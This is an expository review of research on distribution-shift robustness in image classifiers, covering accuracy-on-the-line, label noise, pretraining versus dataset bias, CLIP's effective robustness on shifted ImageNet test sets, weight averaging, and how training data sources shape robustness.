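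Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the fit between ID and OOD accuracy was poor (*R*² of 0.44). When the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that it varied across pixels in the same pattern, *R*² was 0.93. This is the best evidence that the Gaussian model applies at least partly to real networks, though added noise is a synthetic shift.

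Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical model does not predict which natural shifts will produce a straight line. The makers of ImageNet-V2 had already proposed a rival explanation, in which each image has a level of difficulty and each classifier a level of skill, which also produces straight lines on the probit scale. Under this explanation, a new test set can lower accuracy just by containing harder images, and there would then be nothing unfamiliar for pretraining to prepare a classifier for.

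### How wrong labels can reverse the line

The line can also slope downward, as it did for some groups of models on Camelyon17. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) and nuisance features (features unrelated to the right answer) can together cause this. Suppose that some satellite images of hospitals are labeled "school". A network trained until it reproduces every label cannot fit these using the real differences between hospitals and schools, so it has to use incidental details, such as a shadow. It ends up with many small weights on such details. On familiar data their effects mostly cancel out, but if a shift moves many of the details against their weights, the effects add up and can outweigh the real signal.

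For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage. Let *k* be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between *τ* and *M* in size. Let *a* measure how strongly the average shift opposes those weights, *s* the random spread of the shift, and *C* the highest score that the classifier gives any familiar example. If *C* is no more than *kτa*, an example that the classifier had put in the positive class moves to the negative one with probability at least

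1 − e<sup>−*G*</sup>, where *G* = *k*(*τa* − *C*/*k*)² / (2*s*²*M*²).

With invented values (all weights 0.1, *a* = 0.25, *s* = 0.5 and *C* = 1), a classifier that uses 50 nuisance features would get at least 22% of such examples wrong after the shift, and one that uses 100 would get at least 99% wrong.

More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped. A larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. With correct labels, both accuracies rose. However, they had built the shift to push each nuisance feature against the weight the classifier had just learned, which is close to the worst case that Miller and colleagues describe. When they made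 the shift nearly perpendicular to the weights, the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy returned.

Sanyal and colleagues also ran experiments on images, using less contrived shifts. In Colored MNIST, a network sorts handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest, and the color of a digit partly predicts its label. They flipped some of the labels, trained networks of different widths until they made no errors on the training set, and tested them on correctly labeled digits whose color predicted the label much less reliably. When few labels were flipped, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but the correlation became negative when more were flipped.

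The second experiment used five classes from FMoW, with the training data arranged so that 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of region and class. Label noise was then added at a rate of 0.5, and more than 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks were fine-tuned on the result and evaluated on FMoW's usual OOD test. Among networks that fitted every training label, the correlation was negative. It was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when early stopping or other limits kept the networks from memorizing the noisy labels.

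Pretraining on ImageNet did not prevent the reversal, but stopping training sooner did. A noise rate of 0.5 is very high, and the noise was in the fine-tuning labels, so the experiments do not show that noisy captions in a pretraining set have the same effect.

Such reversals may be rare in published comparisons partly because of how researchers choose their tests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular OOD datasets do not include the harmful changes in spurious correlations they are supposed to test. If so, a model can improve in both in-distribution and OOD accuracy on these datasets and still depend on a correlation that will fail elsewhere.

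### Failures to extrapolate and failures from bias

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examines whether pretraining can remove that dependence. It separates two ways a fine-tuned model can fail. The first is poor extrapolation, when the new data contain something absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, a cat-and-dog classifier trained on daytime photographs may fail at night. The second is dataset bias, when the new data contain nothing unfamiliar but a spurious correlation no longer holds. Tortoises in the water would be an example if the fine-tuning data included a few of them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "diversity shift" and "correlation shift".

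Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to help with the first kind of failure but not the second. Their argument starts from logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear classifier. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce the error on the fine-tuning data. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, so it can change the weights only in directions in which those inputs lie. If gradient descent starts from pretrained weights *w*<sub>init</sub>, it therefore arrives at

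*ŵ* = *w*\*<sub>ref</sub> + (the part of *w*<sub>init</sub> perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs),

where *w*\*<sub>ref</sub> depends only on the fine-tuning data.

A simple example is a classifier with three input features: the animal's shape, the background and the darkness of the picture. If every fine-tuning photograph was taken in daytime, darkness is always zero, so fine-tuning never changes its weight. A model that learned to ignore darkness in pretraining will still ignore it, which helps at night. But the fine-tuning data completely determine the weight on the background. If background predicts the animal in those data, gradient descent will reach the same weight whatever value pretraining gave it, even zero, so a larger pretraining set would make no difference.

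### Tests on real networks

To see whether deep networks behave similarly, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with a line fitted to the accuracies of 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness was 1.80 percentage points, although the largest network had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

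They then made artificial shifts of each kind. To create a bias, they gave half of the training pictures a tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint, then tested on pictures with random tints only. For a second bias, they made 500 of the 1,000 classes rare in training and common in the test. To require extrapolation, they trained on normal pictures and tested on tinted or upside-down ones. Networks pretrained with CLIP or on labeled images had almost no effective robustness to the two biases but significant effective robustness to the shifts that required extrapolation. The baseline came from a single network design at successive stages of training, a narrower set of models than usual.

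Natural shifts mix the two kinds of failure, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in each shifted test set. They used it to split each test set into pictures that could have come from ImageNet and pictures that could not. For ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more on the unfamiliar-looking pictures. These were also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but a clear difference remained after they reweighted the two groups to equal difficulty. The familiar-looking groups contained only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions.

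ImageNet-V2 fits this explanation less well. The classifier marked 8,080 of its 10,000 pictures as unlike ImageNet, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on these either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 may contain harder pictures, as its makers had proposed. This is plausible because the two groups are hard to tell apart by eye. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from neither bias nor a failure to extrapolate, so the 1.80-point ceiling on this test set is poor evidence about bias.

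### Removing the bias from the fine-tuning data

If pretraining and methods against bias repair different failures, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, where a model must do well both on images from later years and in its worst region. They addressed the first problem by fine-tuning a CLIP network and the second by retraining the last layer on data reweighted so that each region counted equally. Each measure gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. They also corrected largely different images, as the theory predicts. However, the reweighted data came from outside the training distribution, so part of the gain may come from the newer data rather than from the balance between regions.

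Their more ambitious remedy is to replace a large, biased fine-tuning set with a tiny, unbiased one. They tested it on predicting hair color in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Models trained from scratch on CelebA had high average accuracy but did very badly on their worst group, probably because they used gender to predict hair color. CLIP fine-tuned on the full collection was hardly more robust.

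Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built sets of 64 pictures. Half were real photographs, and the other half were copies in which an image-editing model had changed only the hair, from blond to dark or the reverse, so that only hair color could predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 pictures gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. All the people in the pictures were women, so the model had to extrapolate to men. It did this better than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data, which also needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. A simpler set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women worked too, though less well. Both approaches require knowing what the bias is before removing it, which is far easier for hair color than for an unknown feature of a chest X-ray.

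### Where real models depart from the linear case

The clean division in the theorem requires directions in which the fine-tuning data do not vary at all. Real data have few of these, and rare cases make the division less clear. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues raised the share of class-specific tints from 50% to 90%, pretrained networks gained some effective robustness. Images with random tints had become so scarce in training that handling them partly required extrapolation. Lifu Tu and colleagues had similarly found that pretraining could help language models against spurious correlations, because pretrained models learned more from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining may therefore reduce a strong bias without removing it.

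The theorem also assumes that the training loss has a minimum for gradient descent to reach. A linear classifier that can get every training example right violates this assumption, because it can always lower its logistic loss by scaling up its weights. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, which is the condition under which Sanyal and colleagues found the reversed line.

A fine-tuned model can retain features from pretraining that are not useful for its new task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, although only ImageNet has a class for them. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not have this sensitivity. Freezing the pretrained network and fitting only a new predictor on top is not enough to ensure robustness, since such predictors may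 still exploit spurious correlations, as *GRIT* (2025) points out.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only lightly, with small steps or few passes through the data, it kept substantial effective robustness even under the tint bias, but it was generally less accurate on both the familiar and the shifted pictures. Their negative result therefore applies to models tuned for the best ID accuracy, which is how most practitioners choose, but not to zero-shot models, which never train on the biased task data. For the same reason, averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version can reduce the harm from a biased fine-tuning set.

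## How robust CLIP and its successors are on shifted versions of ImageNet

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labeled photographs, so it cannot learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. To measure the effect, Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so a difference in their accuracy on a shifted test set is a difference in effective robustness.

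| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

CLIP's gain over ResNet-101 is smallest on ImageNet-V2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection process. The 74-point gain on ImageNet-A overstates the difference, because that set contains only pictures that ResNet-50 models got wrong, and ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested a standard ImageNet model of a different design, a vision transformer with 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet. It scored 33.6% on ImageNet-A, so CLIP's lead over it would still be large, at about 43 points.

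OpenAI said in its announcement of CLIP that the model had closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on seven natural shifts (the five above and two sets of video frames).

The networks that Taori and colleagues tested in 2020 included 86 that used methods meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, special data augmentation and changes to the network's design. None of these methods helped consistently on natural shifts. Larger datasets had brought only small gains, which seemed to diminish as the datasets grew, so they expected that progress would need new algorithmic ideas. Within a year, CLIP had made far larger gains than any earlier work, without any method aimed at robustness.

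OpenAI's explanation was that ordinary models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who studies only past exam questions, and that a zero-shot model can't do this. But OpenAI reported that CLIP generalized poorly to images that its pretraining data did not cover. It scored 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, while people score 99.75%.

### What fine-tuning does to the gain

Radford and colleagues tested the cheating explanation by fitting a new last layer to CLIP using ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, about as much as the best models had gained in three years, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Only ImageNet-V2 clearly improved, by 5.8 points. On the other four shifted sets in the table above, accuracy fell by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). These results fit the explanation, though Radford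 and colleagues said they did not know whether spurious correlations were the main source of the ImageNet gain.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tracked how effective robustness changed during fine-tuning. They took networks pretrained on Google's internal collection of 300 million labeled images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 peaked partway through and was gone by the end, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks without pretraining never had a significant amount.

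In these runs, accuracy on the new data kept rising along with ImageNet accuracy, but final accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was no higher than one would expect from any model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues also used one of the pretrained networks zero-shot by matching its original categories to ImageNet's. It was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. This network had never trained on captions, so captions are not necessary for this robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* later traced CLIP's robustness gains mainly to its training data.

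None of the attempts to preserve the robustness worked. One mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data to keep the network from forgetting its earlier task. Accuracy on that task was 63% with the added images, compared with 39% without them, but the network kept no more effective robustness.

A simpler remedy worked better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged the new weights with the old ones:

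*θ* = (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>0</sub> + *αθ*<sub>1</sub>,

where *θ*<sub>0</sub> are the zero-shot weights, *θ*<sub>1</sub> the fine-tuned weights and *α* a number between 0 and 1. The method is called WiSE-FT, and the result is a single network that costs no more to run than either original. An *α* of 0.5 was close to the best choice in most of their experiments. The table gives accuracies in percent for the best CLIP model.

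| Version | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | V2 | Sketch | ObjectNet | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 65.4 |
| Averaged, *α* = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on every test set, but it recovers only part of the effective robustness lost in fine-tuning. By the ImageNet-V2 baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, the zero-shot model is 5.8 points above the expected accuracy, the fine-tuned model almost exactly matches it, and the averaged model is 1.8 points above it.

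Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays in a region where the error remains low. The two models also make different mistakes. In experiments that retrained only the last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged model's predictions tended to follow whichever model was better on those pictures.

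The method also helps with the problem that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to fine-tuning settings. Two learning rates (training step sizes) gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart.

### The dispute over the measurement

All these calculations start from ImageNet accuracy, even for models that never trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that this choice creates much of CLIP's apparent advantage. They trained some models on ImageNet and small CLIP models on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr. They also made a test set from held-out YFCC photographs, which they labeled automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's class names.

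They then plotted every model's ImageNet-V2 accuracy twice, once against its ImageNet accuracy and once against its YFCC accuracy. In the first plot, the line for the YFCC models is mostly above the line for the ImageNet models, so training on YFCC seems to make a model more robust. In the second, the order reverses and the ImageNet models seem more robust, even though the models and their ImageNet-V2 scores are the same. This happens because a model tends to do worse on a test set drawn from another model's training source. The baseline then predicts a low score on ImageNet-V2 too, and the model scores higher than predicted.

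Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both test sets at once:

*β*(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w*<sub>x</sub> logit(*x*) + *w*<sub>y</sub> logit(*y*) + *b*).

Here *x* is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, *y* is its accuracy on the test set from the other source, and expit is the inverse of the logit. They find the weights *w*<sub>x</sub> and *w*<sub>y</sub> and the constant *b* by least squares, using more than 100 models, some of them trained on mixtures of the two sources. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the distance from it:

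*ρ*(*f*) = acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*f*) − *β*(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*), acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*)).

On this measure, the gains nearly disappear. Averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP models trained on 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. In the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models, a line based on ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in (rescaled) ImageNet-R accuracy, while a plane based on both ImageNet and LAION accuracy explained 98%.

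The zero is less decisive than it looks because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane partly to the CLIP models they then measured against it. Models left out of the fit are a fairer test. For the LAION-trained models of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but it was still 7.49 points on ImageNet-R.

It's also debatable what the second test set controls for. Broad training may be what makes a model good at recognizing both LAION's pictures and drawings. If so, including LAION accuracy in the baseline subtracts the benefit of broad data before the comparison begins. For someone who needs a classifier for drawings, CLIP is still far better than an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet accuracy. The result of Shi and colleagues instead undermines the idea that CLIP generalizes beyond its own training data better than an ImageNet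 model generalizes beyond ImageNet. That idea matters most for shifts that the web does not cover.

Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what data each model was trained on, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it directly to the original CLIP, whose training images are private. They also trained their own models on far fewer images than OpenAI used for CLIP, and they left out ImageNet-A because of how its creators selected the pictures.

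### Where the gains are small or missing

The size of CLIP's advantage also depends on the kind of picture. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP models with models of the same design trained on ImageNet. One CLIP vision transformer scored 63.4% on ImageNet, while its ImageNet-trained counterpart scored 78.7%. The CLIP model was more accurate on only two of seven natural shifts, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These consist largely of drawings and other renditions, which are common on the web but not in ImageNet.

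CLIP's large gains disappear on synthetic shifts. CLIP models were less accurate than their counterparts on pictures with added noise, blur or simulated weather, and on those repainted in the style of artworks. Much of this gap is probably due to their lower ImageNet accuracy, since Wang and colleagues found that the two groups had comparable effective robustness. CLIP also learned to respond to written words, so text in a picture can mislead it, a weakness that ordinary classifiers mostly lack. When Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class on each ImageNet picture, the accuracy of a larger CLIP transformer fell from 66.9% to 45.6%, while that of its counterpart fell only from 84.2% to 80.1%. This is a deliberate attack, but ordinary photographs also contain words, such as those on shop signs and labels.

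In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models that had no training on captions. They used the labels of *ImageNet-X* (2022), which record how ImageNet pictures differ from typical pictures of their class, for example in color, pose or background. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six of ten factors, including unusual colors, textures and sizes. They did about equally well on unusual backgrounds and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. These two weaknesses matter for the 2021 problem statement, whose main example was a stop sign that may be tilted or partly hidden.

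More data from the same source did not change this profile. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend on each factor. Changing the source did change it, with LAION models handling unusual shapes better and models trained on OpenAI's collection handling unusual poses and backgrounds better.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer image encoders score considerably higher on these test sets. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them zero-shot under one protocol: Meta's PE-Core-L, Google's SigLIP 2 and Nvidia's C-RADIOv4. All three are medium-sized, with roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters, so their scores are not the upper limit. The table compares their accuracies, in percent, with those Radford and colleagues reported for the best CLIP model.

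| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 77.1 | 60.2 |
| C-RADIOv4 | 81.1 | 75.1 | 94.6 | 80.9 | 68.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 95.8 | 85.6 | 76.0 |
| PE-Core-L | 83.6 | 77.9 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 73.5 |

ImageNet-R is close to saturated, since the three newer models are within about a point of each other and near the top of the scale. On ImageNet-A, PE-Core-L gets about as many pictures right as people do. (Both sets have only 200 classes, which makes them easier than the full ImageNet task and explains how a model can score higher on them than on ImageNet.)

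Accuracy still drops on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which both use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. PE-Core-L scores 5.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, and 10.1 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, the three newer models score 4 to 5 points above what the baseline of Andreassen and colleagues predicts from their ImageNet accuracy, while the 2021 CLIP model scored 5.9 points above. On this test set, CLIP's successors are more accurate than CLIP but no more robust relative to their ImageNet accuracy.

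Errors in ImageNet's labels make further progress hard to measure. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that CLIP's newer successors all score between 83% and 85% on the original validation set and between 91% and 93% on a cleaned version. Many of their apparent mistakes may therefore be label errors, and differences of a point or two between them mean little. Label errors also complicate the measurement of effective robustness, which is based on ImageNet accuracy.

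Researchers mostly test the general multimodal models of 2026, which answer questions about pictures in words, on tasks other than ImageNet classification. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot results on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes, each with an in-distribution (ID) and an out-of-distribution (OOD) version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ID versions and 80.6% on the OOD versions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The models weren't trained on the ID versions either, so these drops of 12 points or more may only mean that the OOD versions are harder.

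## Training experiments: which ingredient makes CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions instead of labels, its text prompts at test time, and its contrastive loss, which compares true image-caption pairs with false ones. We can't tell from its scores alone which difference made it robust. If it was the number of images, training on more would be enough to make models robust, but if it was the captions or the loss, a hospital could use the method without images from the web.

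Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues tested these five candidates in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They attribute nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness to the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images in the training set and their proportions.

### Captions against labels on the same images

To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues needed pictures that had both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet lists each picture's web address. The researchers used these addresses to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 pictures from the standard ImageNet training set. For 94% of the pictures, the text includes the class name.

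One ResNet-50 image network learned to match pictures to captions with CLIP's loss, and another learned to predict labels. The caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%. A fair comparison of robustness needs models with similar ImageNet accuracy, which can be produced by training networks on the labels of random subsets of the data.

| Training | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
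|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

If captions made no difference to robustness, the caption-trained network should score between the 30% and 40% label-trained networks. It does on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R. It scores a little lower than both label-trained networks on ImageNet-Sketch and a little higher than both on ObjectNet, so captions may have helped slightly with ObjectNet's odd viewpoints and backgrounds. Both kinds of network are far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP models.

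A network trained on fewer than half a million captions may learn too little language to benefit from it, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not rise. In another variant, they replaced each caption with a template containing only the class name. This network used CLIP's loss and reached 50.5% on ImageNet, but it was no more robust than the label-trained networks.

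### Loss, prompts, size and distribution

Fang and colleagues also tested several image-only networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses, and found little or no effective robustness. Together with the template result, this is good evidence that the contrastive loss alone is not enough to make a model robust.

They also ran over a hundred tests of prompts on a trained CLIP model, varying the templates, class names and number of synonyms, and sometimes adding random words. Some prompts seemed to raise effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on the original and shifted test sets.

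They ruled out dataset size mostly based on the earlier experiments with random subsets, which do not settle whether a larger dataset helps by including new kinds of images.

The direct evidence that the training distribution makes CLIP robust comes from YFCC-15M, the collection of captioned Flickr photographs. Fang and colleagues started with a network trained on the photographs alone by SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognize two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million of the photographs (11.4% of the collection), which they labeled by searching the captions for ImageNet class names. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two were about equally robust for their accuracy, and both were above the ImageNet line.

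The captions still supplied the labels here, but the training used no language model. More recent work at Meta suggests that CLIP's accuracy doesn't depend on training with language either. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), image-only models trained on the same web images as CLIP matched it on many standard vision tests and on answering questions about pictures.

The argument about distribution depends on the ImageNet baseline that Shi and colleagues criticized, and most of the YFCC models' advantage disappears on their measure. This criticism applies less to the finding that captions add little, because both networks in that comparison were trained on the same images.

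### Six web sources and their mixtures

If the training distribution matters, some parts of the web should produce more robust models than others. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on image-text pairs from six sources: Flickr (YFCC), Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million pairs.

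No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on Reddit images had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources fell on the same line.

Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The resulting line fell between those for the two sources, so mixing them did not combine their strengths. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line, and varying the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave results on the mixture's line, so a developer could estimate the effect of adding a source without training on the combined data.

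Their explanation starts from a linear model like that of Miller and colleagues, but lets the training data have a different class center from either test set. Let *θ*<sub>1</sub> be the class center in the reference test, *θ*<sub>2</sub> the center in the shifted test, and *ρ*<sub>1</sub> and *ρ*<sub>2</sub> the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each. For a classifier trained on data centered at *θ*, the line on the probit scale has

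slope = *ρ*<sub>2</sub> cos(*θ*<sub>2</sub>, *θ*) / (*ρ*<sub>1</sub> cos(*θ*<sub>1</sub>, *θ*)).

Each cosine measures how closely the training data point in the same direction as a test set. The number of training examples does not appear, because it multiplies both (rescaled) accuracies by the same factor. Mixing sources A and B replaces *θ* with a weighted average, *wθ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*θ*<sub>B</sub>. Written out, the slope for the mixture is

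(*wu*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*u*<sub>B</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>) / (*wu*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*u*<sub>B</sub>),

where *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> are the slopes for each source alone, and *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the products *θ*<sub>1</sub>·*θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>1</sub>·*θ*<sub>B</sub>. As long as both sources are of some use for the reference test, this is a weighted average and must lie between the two slopes. With slopes of 0.6 and 0.9 and equal weights, for example, it is 0.75.

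A linear classifier has to compromise between sources because it has only one set of weights. A deep network could in principle learn to handle sketches from one source and odd viewpoints from another, so the theory describes these results better than it predicts what larger networks will do. In the theoretical model, accuracy on both tests also rises with the number of examples, so a large mixture can do better on shifted images than a small set from the best source, even though the mixture's line is intermediate.

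The choice of data source may also matter less as collections grow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models of the same size trained on different large collections, and their error rates on ImageNet-R ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5%. But the size of the collections may not explain this narrow range, since large, broad crawls probably resemble one another more than Flickr resembles Shutterstock.

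### Quantity and diversity in wildlife photographs

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained networks on many versions of ImageNet and other datasets, fine-tuned them on iWildCam's 129,809 camera-trap photographs, and tested them on photographs from both the training cameras and new ones. They based the score on F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications.

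The number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as networks with no pretraining. Those pretrained on 25,000 were clearly more robust, and adding more images increased robustness further. The detail of the labels mattered less. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced robustness slightly, and pretraining with only five very broad classes still gave part of the gain.

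Varying the diversity of the pretraining images had almost no effect on robustness. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, a few classes with many images each worked as well as many classes with few images each. Drawing each broad class from 12 subclasses instead of four made no difference either. Networks pretrained only on ImageNet's objects were as robust as those pretrained only on its animals, although the task was to identify animals.

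Pretraining on fractals, which are computer-generated geometric patterns, also helped, but less. Miller and colleagues had conjectured that pretraining on ImageNet helps on iWildCam because ImageNet's photographs show objects from many viewpoints. The fractal result suggests that this is at most part of the explanation, since fractals contain no objects.

Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned several CLIP models, including OpenAI's, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. All fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. This limits the paper's conclusion about data quantity. Increasing the pretraining data from 5,000 images to roughly a million raised the line, but using 400 million pairs, from a different source and with a different training method, raised it no further.

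### Whether the findings conflict

One of the two papers tested CLIP models zero-shot, so everything they had learned about a class came from the pretraining data. The other fine-tuned its networks on iWildCam, so they all learned to recognize the animals from the same photographs, and pretraining could affect only what fine-tuning left unchanged.

This difference also explains why the amount of data moved the line in only one case. When researchers shrink a model's only training set, the model still learns from the same kind of data. Ramanujan and colleagues shrank the pretraining set but left the fine-tuning set, iWildCam, unchanged, so the smaller the pretraining set, the more the networks resembled ones trained only on iWildCam.

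The shifts also differed. In "Quality Not Quantity", the choice of source mattered most on drawings and other renditions, whereas iWildCam's test images are still camera-trap photographs. The choice of source also made no difference in that study on ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs, although it did on ObjectNet, which contains only photographs too. The iWildCam result does not represent fine-tuning in general. Pretraining left the line unchanged on FMoW, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles, it changes the line only for some pairs of styles.

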